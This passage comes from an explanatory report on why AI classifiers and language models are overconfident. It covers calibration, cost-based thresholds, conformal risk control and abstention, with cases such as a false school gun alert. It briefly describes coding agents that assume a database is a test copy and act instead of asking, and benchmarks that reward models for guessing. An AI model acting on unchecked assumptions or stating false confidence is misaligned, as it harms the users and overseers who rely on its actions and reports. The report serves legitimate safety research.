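*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also gives experimental and theoretical evidence that GRPO-style training worsens calibration. Its experiments used mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) helps explain why the habit of stating high confidence is hard to remove. If a model nearly always gives the same high figure, it rarely gives a lower one during reinforcement learning, so training has few chances to reward lower confidence.

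### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models create the same incentive. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On 1,000 questions where its best guess has a 30% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 300 points and makes about 700 errors, while one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Letting a model search for information doesn't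 change the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search fails.

The same applies to agents that must decide whether something is dangerous. One of the nine benchmarks, SWE-bench, tests whether a model's repair to a program passes a set of checks. An agent that stops to ask which database it may change produces no repair, so it scores the same as one that damages the program. If developers choose models by such scores, they may favour those that assume the database is a test copy and carry on. That would fit the behaviour of the coding agents Ji and colleagues tested, which usually picked a plausible target instead of asking.

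Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering when it is unsure, but not for sounding certain, since a guess labelled "30% sure" would score the same. The incentive argument therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence, which needs another cause, such as the reinforcement learning that Ma and colleagues describe. Benchmarks also affect a model only through its developers, who can choose to reward other things, including correctly admitting uncertainty.

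Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. A test of accuracy alone would not show that another model guesses wrongly less often than the most accurate one.

### Does reasoning make models more or less confident?

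Studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, seem to disagree. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers. Longer reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

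*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table gives the calibration errors for three pairs on two sets of factual questions, where reasoning makes little difference to accuracy.

| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
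|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.9% and 4.2% | 29.7% and 19.5% |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 8.4% and 2.9% | 24.6% and 20.9% |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 13.0% and 10.4% | 30.2% and 28.8% |

Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of two high confidence ratings, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and that it worsened when they removed the steps in which the model considered alternatives or went back over its work. Their tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, which looks like a copying error. The pairs in the table above do not depend on those figures.

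Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models that had also been through later training, and such non-reasoning models are often very overconfident. Mei and colleagues varied how long a reasoning model reasons. A model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still become overconfident when it reasons for longer. Even the better models in the table had errors of around 20% or more on NonambigQA.

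Calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. Mei and colleagues found good calibration on tasks that mainly require retrieving knowledge and poor calibration on tasks that require expertise. They point out that high accuracy can hide overconfidence.

Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reports that both models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model overconfident, although it is unclear from these results which part of the training helped.

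### Many errors are not confident

The causes above can make a network confident in a wrong label, but in Gogulapati's experiment, wrong labels usually came with less confidence than right ones. The network mislabeled 708 of 10,000 test pictures. When Gogulapati ranked the pictures by how evenly the network had spread its probabilities, 700 of the errors fell in the less certain half and only eight in the more certain half.

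The network was overconfident on average, but its confidence was still useful for choosing which labels to check. Sending a person the 1,000 pictures it was least certain about would have caught about 60% of the errors. These were ordinary mistakes on familiar kinds of pictures, and the most common was confusing cats with dogs. The result is weak evidence about objects the network has never seen, or about a hazard that has become more common since training.

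Confidence would have been less useful for finding GPT-6 Sol's errors in judging invented information, because most of them came with high confidence.

### Which causes fit which domain

| Domain | Most likely causes of confident errors |
|---|---|
| Road perception | Closed label sets, unfamiliar objects and rare hazards |
| Medical images and questions | Shortcuts, missing labels and changes in how common a disease is |
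| Content moderation | Wrong or inconsistent labels and rare kinds of harm |
| Language-model agents | Rewards for finishing tasks, and training in which most situations were harmless |

The Tempe crash only partly fits this table. The car's software kept changing its label for the woman, which suggests low confidence. Better-calibrated probabilities would have helped only if the software had used them to slow the car.

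In medicine, shortcuts are the cause with the best direct evidence, which comes from the chest drain example and from models that answered questions without seeing the X-ray. Those models' confidence was partly justified on the test, but it would be useless for a patient whose X-ray showed something unexpected.

In moderation systems that score each kind of harm separately, gaps in the policy and the training labels matter more than softmax. Guard models built from language models can also inherit effects of later training, which may explain some of their overconfidence.

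Rewards are a plausible cause of agents' confidence in wrong labels, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the measurements come from mathematics and factual questions, where a program can check the answer, and agents rarely give a probability that a database is live. Training also cannot explain everything that happens during a long task, such as Mythos 5's growing commitment to an earlier interpretation of its situation.

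## Calibration and the choice of threshold

Developers can correct a trained system's probabilities without retraining it, but this helps with hazards only if the system uses the corrected probabilities to decide when to act. If it picks the most probable label, it will still label a hazard "harmless" when the correction raises the hazard's probability from 2% to 12.5%. The system needs a threshold below 50%, and the right one depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause.

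### Why a low calibration error can hide hazards

The expected calibration error (ECE), introduced earlier for guard models, groups predictions with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. The average weights each bin by its number of predictions, so a small bin has little effect on the ECE, even if it contains most of the hazards.

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages, of which 50 are dangerous, and labels them all safe. It labels 9,900 of them with 99.9% confidence, and 9,890 of those are safe, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is practically zero. It labels the other 100 with 90% confidence, but 40 of them are dangerous, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Those 100 messages are only 1% of the total, so the ECE is 0.3%. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE of about 4% to 10%, so this filter would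 look excellent by that measure even though it missed all 50 dangerous messages.

Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it would be 30 points, a much better warning. But the result depends on where the bins begin and end. If the filter had given the 100 doubtful messages 95% confidence, all 10,000 messages would have fallen into one of the 15 equal-width bins that Guo and colleagues used, and the largest gap would have been about 0.35 points.

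Another option is to compute the ECE on real hazards alone, as Hu did for OLMo-2-7B. This can reveal confident misses, but it can also make a well-calibrated system look badly calibrated. If a system gives 100 cases a hazard probability of 5% and five of them are hazards, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But on those five hazards alone, it was 95% confident and always wrong, so its ECE is 95%. A better check is to group cases by their hazard probability and count the hazards in each group, especially near the threshold. In the filter's doubtful group, the hazard probability was 10%, but 40% of the cases were hazards.

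### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides every score by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. If training has tripled all of a network's scores, as in the earlier carton example, a temperature of 3 restores the original scores.

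Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that the network did not train on. Minimising the same loss during training helped make the network overconfident, because a large network can memorise its training data. Choosing a temperature adjusts only one number, which isn't enough to fit a calibration set that closely.

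In Guo and colleagues' tests, the method cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and another's from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that mixes the scores of different classes, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it fitted the calibration set too closely. All these tests used new pictures of the same kind as those in the calibration set.

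Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a form of temperature scaling that needs only the probabilities. With two categories, a hazard probability of $p$ becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A hazard probability of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. The square root is 1 to 7, or a probability of 0.125. This is about six times the original probability, but it is still below a threshold of 0.5, so the system still classifies the hazard as harmless.

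A higher temperature would not change that label. As the temperature rises, the probability approaches 50% but never crosses it. With more categories, the top label still stays the same, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the scores that never changes the top label. This appeals to developers who don't want to lose accuracy, but a system that acts on its top label will make the same mistakes after temperature scaling as before.

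Temperature scaling can also make overconfidence worse. If a network labels every example in the calibration set correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the procedure pushes its confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by chance when the set is small and hazards are rare, since the set may contain no hazard that the network misses. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy.

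### Corrections that treat categories differently

Per-class calibration corrects each category's probabilities separately. If 8% of the calibration cases with a "person" probability near 2% turn out to show people, the software replaces 2% with 8% in similar future cases. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes another variant, which computes a separate temperature for each class.

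Some of these corrections can change the top label. Guo and colleagues counted this as a drawback of the binning methods they tested, because it lowered accuracy. For rare hazards it may be an advantage, since a system can catch many more of them while losing only a little accuracy. But enough examples are hard to find. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 labelled messages contain only about ten hazards, too few to estimate a separate correction with any precision.

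Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It gives a guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any higher probability for one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability for a real message by that label's probability for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

WildGuard, for example, gave an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of "safe" and 0.5% of "unsafe". If a real message has a 1% probability of "unsafe", contextual calibration divides 1% by 0.5% and 99% by 99.5%, then rescales the results to total 100%, which raises the probability of "unsafe" to about 67%. With two labels, the correction therefore has the same effect on the final label as lowering the threshold from 50% to 0.5%.

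Liu and colleagues tried both methods on guard models, most of which were overconfident. They chose each model's temperature on one small test set and applied it to the other test sets, as a company might have to if it had no labelled examples of its own traffic. The table shows some of their average ECEs.

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
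| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

The improvements are much smaller than those for image classifiers, and contextual calibration made the calibration of several models much worse. The variation in WildGuard's results is consistent with a threshold of 0.5%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which includes many harmless messages, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. A model that flags nearly everything would do very well on the first set and badly on the second.

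### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a system has to decide whether to treat a case as a hazard, and the true probability that it is one is $p$. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If the system acts, it risks a false alarm, with an average cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. If it doesn't, it risks a miss, with an average cost of $p\,C_M$. Acting is cheaper when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which rearranges to

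$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The threshold should be 0.5 only if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/21, about 0.048. The warehouse robot's 2% threshold implies that hitting a person is only 49 times as bad as slowing down for a carton, which seems far too low.

| Original hazard probability | After scaling at temperature 2 | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 0.048 |
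|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.125 | Harmless | Hazard |
| 0.0001 | about 0.01 | Harmless | Harmless |

The 0.02 case needs both changes because its original probability is below 0.048 and its corrected probability is below 0.5. The system still misses the 0.0001 case, a hazard it confidently misclassified. To catch it at this temperature, the developers would have to treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm and accept false alarms from every harmless case with a similar score.

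With two categories, the developers could have skipped temperature scaling and lowered the threshold on the original probabilities to 1/401, or about 0.0025. This would have selected exactly the same cases, because temperature scaling doesn't change which of two cases has the higher hazard probability. With three or more categories, it can change the order slightly. Calibration is still useful because without it, a developer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm has no way of knowing that the right threshold is 0.0025.

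The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that correct decisions cause no loss and that every false alarm causes the same loss. False alarms can also lead people to weaken the system, as when Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared unnecessary stops.

### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police detained students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system mistakenly flagged one of them as possibly holding a gun. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating a bag of crisps while waiting for a lift home from football practice. Officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

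The system, made by Omnilert, searches school camera footage for objects that look like firearms. It raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23.

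Accounts of what caused the alert differ. A company spokesperson said that lighting on the crisp bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. But Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, The Banner reported.

Thousands of alerts had gone to staff since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to contact the police. That rate alone doesn't show that the threshold was too low. Acting on a 1% chance of a gun makes sense if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a possible shooting is easily that much worse than losing a minute of a reviewer's time.

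Sending armed police to a false alarm does far more harm than asking someone to look at a picture. If we arbitrarily assume that it is a tenth as bad as missing a real gun, the threshold for sending police should be a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. A system therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. In principle the district had this, because reviewers were supposed to validate an alert before anyone called the police. But 15 people received the original alert, including ten from the police department, and the principal acted on it without going through the reviewers. A false alert at the low threshold did little harm only as long as cancelling it reliably stopped any further response.

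*AI Misfire* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Omnilert said its system "operated as designed". That may be true of the software, but the alert still led to an armed response. Four students sued the company, the county and others on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) reports that they want a court to bar the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

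The students' complaint alleges that the system was 90% confident that the bag was a gun, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). If most alerts with that figure were false, it was not a calibrated probability of a gun, though the company may never have intended it as one. Anyone who received an alert marked 90% could reasonably have read it as a 90% chance of a gun. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes a set threshold that an alert must meet before it goes to the company's monitoring staff and then to the school, so the score also affects which alerts people see.

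Raising the threshold would reduce such false alarms but could also cause the system to miss real guns. Omnilert also supplied the system at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student*. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) recounts that a shooting there in January 2025 killed one student, and that the system raised no alert before the gunfire began. Company executives blamed the camera angles. If the cameras never had a clear view of the gun, a lower threshold would not have helped, because the software had nothing to classify.

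### Better calibration without better ranking

Changing the temperature or the threshold cannot separate a hazard from a harmless case with the same score. The system needs more information to tell them apart. One candidate is feature distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the average representation of its predicted class. An unusual object might be far from that average even when the network gives its label a high score.

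Gogulapati tested this in ShiftGuard, using the overconfident image classifier described earlier. One score estimated the chance of a wrong label from two measures of the classifier's confidence, and another also used feature distance. A good score should rank wrong labels as more doubtful than right ones.

| | Confidence only | Confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random wrong label as more doubtful than a random right one | 92.4% | 88.1% |
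| Wrong labels among the 5,000 most trusted | 8 | 34 |
| ECE of the estimated chance of error | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, especially among the labels with the highest confidence. The calibration error still fell slightly, though Gogulapati cautions that the difference is too small to mean much. A developer who chose between the scores by calibration alone would have picked the one with four times as many errors among the 5,000 most trusted labels.

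This result is narrow because Gogulapati trained one network once and used a simple measure of distance. A better measure might have helped. The ShiftGuard experiment also included no distribution shift. Feature distance should be most useful for inputs unlike the training data, so the test provides little evidence about whether feature distance could help a car recognise an unfamiliar object.

### Changing the training

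Developers can also take costs into account during training. In cost-weighted training, they multiply the loss on each hazard by a weight $w$. For cases with a true hazard probability of $p$, the average loss is then lowest when the network's output is

$$q = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + 1 - p}$$

With a weight of 20, the output reaches 0.5 when $p$ is 1/21, so in the ideal case the weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.048. By design, it also makes the probabilities too high, so developers shouldn't do both. A network trained with a weight of 20 and then used with a threshold of 0.048 would in effect treat a miss as 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

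Real networks are not ideal, so weighting might also teach them more about what hazards look like. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave rare harms extra weight, their small moderation network blocked more harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would also have done both. Testing whether weighting did anything more would require lowering the unweighted network's threshold until both networks had the same false alarm rate, then comparing how many harmful prompts each missed.

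Training with outlier examples, such as Hein and colleagues' noise images, addresses a different problem, a network's overconfidence about inputs that fit none of its categories. Combined with a low threshold, it could make a system cautious about unfamiliar objects. If the warehouse robot gave an unknown object equal probabilities of being a carton, a person or a forklift, the 33% for "person" would exceed the 2% threshold and the robot would slow down. With 1,000 categories, each would get only 0.1%, so the software would have to add up the probabilities of the dangerous categories or use a separate test for unfamiliar objects.

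### Bounding the miss rate

Setting a threshold by weighing missed hazards against false alarms requires calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that works without them. Developers choose the average miss rate they will accept, $\alpha$, and use known hazards to find a threshold that meets it.

They first collect $n$ hazards that the system did not train on and record the score that the system gives each one. For any threshold, $m$ is the number of these hazards that score below it, which the system would miss. They then choose the highest threshold for which

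$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 199 known hazards and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%.

If a new hazard is like the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking of all the scores. The system misses the hazard only if that score is among the lowest ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 200. The guarantee depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the system is badly overconfident.

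The formula also gives the minimum number of known hazards the developers need. Even if the threshold misses none of them, $1/(n+1)$ must be no larger than the target, so a 5% target requires at least 19 known hazards, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With fewer, the developers can meet the target only by flagging everything.

*CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the method to software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It calculates the average over hazards alone, so harmless orders cannot improve the result. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate phones, but bounds the average rate of harmful actions over all steps, which is a weaker guarantee when hazards are rare. If 1% of an agent's steps are dangerous, the agent can carry out all of them and still have a harmful action rate of only 1%. The risk also accumulates over a task, so at a rate of 1% per step, an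 agent that takes 50 steps could have up to a 50% chance of doing something harmful.

The simple rule works when developers adjust a single setting and moving it in one direction never increases the number of errors. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, uses the rule to limit invented statements. Limiting omissions requires adjusting two settings at once, so CARE uses a different statistical procedure for them.

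Developers could easily read too much into the guarantee, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets and kinds of hazard. A threshold chosen from one calibration set may miss more hazards than the target allows. With 199 hazards and nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The miss rate may also be much higher for some kinds of hazard than for others. The hypothetical chest X-ray network described earlier would meet a 12% target while missing 40% of patients without drains.

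A stricter approach requires the bound to hold with high probability for the calibration set actually used. Gogulapati did this for the overall error rate among the labels that the system accepts without further checks. One rule used entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities. With a target error rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration pictures, this rule accepted 84.8% of the test pictures, and 2.1% of those had wrong labels. With 250 calibration pictures, it accepted 70.8%, and the rules that used feature distance could not meet the target.

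None of these bounds limits false alarms. If more than 5% of known hazards have scores of 0.0001 or lower, a 5% miss rate requires a threshold no higher than 0.0001, and the system will flag every harmless case that scores above it. The method shows how many false alarms to expect at a given miss rate, but it can't improve a poor classifier.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Calibration and conformal risk control both depend on new cases resembling the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) informally describes this as assuming that the calibration data are a representative sample for the new lung scan. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that the old and new cases are equally likely to arrive in any order.

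This assumption often fails. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which distribution shift worsened both accuracy and calibration. A correction that works on familiar cases may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones.

A change in the base rate can make calibrated probabilities wrong. In the earlier example, a hospital moved its software from a screening programme to a clinic where the disease was far more common. A temperature chosen on the screening data would not help at the clinic, because the probabilities were already right for the screening programme. Developers have to correct the odds for the new base rate before they apply the threshold.

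Conformal risk control calibrated only on hazards is less sensitive to this change. If the disease looks the same in both places, the bound on the miss rate still holds, because the calculation never used the healthy cases. The bound fails when the hazards change, for example if the clinic sees an unusual form of the disease.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) shows how to calculate how much such a change could weaken the guarantee. The method uses total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. In the simplest case, this distance is added to the bound, so a distance of 10 percentage points turns a guarantee of at most 5% misses into one of at most 15%. Developers can also give more weight to the calibration cases they expect to be most relevant, as long as they set the weights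 without looking at the data.

The distance between the calibration data and new hazards is hard to measure before those hazards appear. CRC-Screen estimates it by comparing the score distributions of the calibration and test data, which its description calls "a coarse but workable proxy". A car company can't make that comparison for a hazard that none of its cars has encountered. If its calibration set contained only pedestrians on crosswalks, a 1% bound would not guarantee anything about a woman pushing a bicycle across the middle of the road.

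## Abstention and training models to abstain

A filter with a single threshold has to pass or block every message, even when it has little basis for either. Abstention lets the system ask, hand the case to a person, or stop instead. This helps with hazards that the system is unsure about, but not with those it confidently labels harmless.

### Chow's rule with three actions

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline to choose a label. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and declining costs $c$. If the best label has a probability $p_{\max}$ of being right, choosing it costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Declining is therefore cheaper when

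$$p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. The classifier picks a category only if its probability is above 80%, and otherwise abstains. It makes the same choice at 88% as at 96%, so its probability estimates need to be accurate only near the cut-offs.

Chow's rule treats all wrong labels as equally bad, which is unsuitable for hazards. Suppose instead that a miss has a loss of 20, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and review by a person has a loss of 0.3. If a message has a hazard probability of $p$, the filter can label it harmless, with an expected loss of $20p$; label it hazardous, with an expected loss of $1-p$; or send it to a person, with a loss of 0.3.

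| Action | Average cost | Cost when $p$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $20p$ | 1.00 |
| Block | $1-p$ | 0.95 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Asking has a lower expected loss than passing when $20p > 0.3$, or $p > 0.015$, and a lower expected loss than blocking when $1 - p > 0.3$, or $p < 0.70$. The filter should therefore pass messages with $p$ below 1.5%, block those above 70%, and ask about the rest. Without the option to ask, it would have to block every message above 4.8%, the threshold at which blocking has a lower expected loss than passing.

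A filter should ask for a review only when the review has a lower expected loss than both passing and blocking the input. At a hazard probability of 4.8%, passing and blocking each have an expected loss of about 0.95, and at any other probability one of them has a lower loss than that. If the expected loss from a review is more than 0.95, the filter should never ask for one.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. As *READY or Not* (2026) points out, the share of cases that a system defers doesn't show what happens to them afterwards. If the reviewer misses one hazard in ten, the expected loss from asking is $0.3 + 2p$, and the range of hazard probabilities for which asking is the best option narrows to between about 1.7% and 23%. The filter should then block a message with a 40% hazard probability without asking.

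*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that separate cut-offs for each category can help.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, distinguishes asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"). Both pause the task, but an agent that is good at one may be bad at the other.

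### Reviews, coverage and risk

When hazards are rare, most reviews are of harmless cases. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 messages are dangerous. If the filter is calibrated, its hazard probabilities add up to about 100, so at most 6,667 messages can have a probability of 1.5% or more. Suppose the filter sends 60 of the dangerous messages and 2% of the harmless ones to a reviewer. The reviewer then reads about 2,060 messages, or 34 for each dangerous one. If each review counts as a loss of 0.3, the reviews add about 620 in losses and prevent up to 1,200 from misses, so they are worthwhile under these assumptions. But a reviewer who approves about 33 harmless messages for every dangerous one may read less carefully.

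Researchers describe this trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases decided}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions}}{\text{cases decided}}$$

Raising the confidence threshold for a decision lowers coverage and usually risk. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why both numbers matter. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right makes far fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest about. To tell which model abstains better, one has to compare their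 risks at the same coverage.

Risk has the same weakness as accuracy when hazards are rare, so the miss rate on hazards needs a curve of its own.

Hu tested this kind of abstention on moderation, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. The table shows each model's error rate on all messages and on the half it was most confident about, as if a person had reviewed the other half.

| Model | All messages | Most confident half |
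|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Reviewing half of all messages is a lot of work, and OLMo-2-7B still misclassified about a quarter of the rest. Most of its errors were misses. The published rates imply that it would have confidently passed about 15% of all harmful messages even if all its false alarms had stayed in the confident half.

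Low confidence may also be a poor guide to which messages need review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a moderation model can be more confident about the posts that people disagree about most, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. Reviewers who see only low-confidence posts would then miss many of those that most need human judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the concern that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, because models are often less certain about groups that were rare in their training data.

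### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

In the methods described so far, a rule outside the model determines when it abstains. Developers can also train a language model to abstain on its own. In the simplest method, they ask the model a set of training questions, find the ones it can't answer, change those answers to "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. R-Tuning is a well-known example. Its labels go out of date as the model changes, because a later version may be able to answer questions that the earlier one couldn't.

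Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current answers. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Another, UCPO, adjusts the rewards during training.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a filter outside the model. The filter uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is right. They tested three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Each row of the table compares the risks at whatever coverage the trained model had.

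| Method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Model trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than adding a probe to the original model. TruthRL did better, but mainly because its training also taught the model to answer more questions correctly. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. Ordinary training for accuracy followed by a probe gave the lowest average risk in every row, although its lead over TruthRL was small.

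The outside filter also has the practical advantage that its operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has one built-in level of caution. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a trained selector beat a calibrated confidence filter on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. However, the experiments did not establish that the selector abstains reliably on other data.

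### Penalising wrong answers

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

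$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$, the chance of being right, is greater than the target $t$. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't fit their formula.) The target matters because different uses need different levels of caution. An honest model can do well at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target stated in the instructions.

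Training one model to follow different targets proved difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target in each training question and applied the matching penalty, but the model ignored the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to GRPO, the training method described earlier, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards usually cancels out the size of the penalty.

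Suppose six of eight responses are correct and two are wrong. With a 50% target the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a 90% target they are 1 and −9. After dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the wrong responses have an advantage of −1.73 in both cases, so training doesn't teach the model to treat the two targets differently. Without the division, the advantages are −1.5 and −7.5. The same cancellation might explain why changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining had so little effect, since TruthRL also uses GRPO.

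The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. It also gradually shrinks all the rewards for high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. This does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than declining. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics and factual questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, declined more questions, from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

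That is real control, but 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall was worst on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got 8.3% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, the published shortfalls imply that only about 9% of its answers were right, averaged over all the targets. It declined many questions but was hardly better at picking out the ones it knew.

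### Rewarding honest confidence

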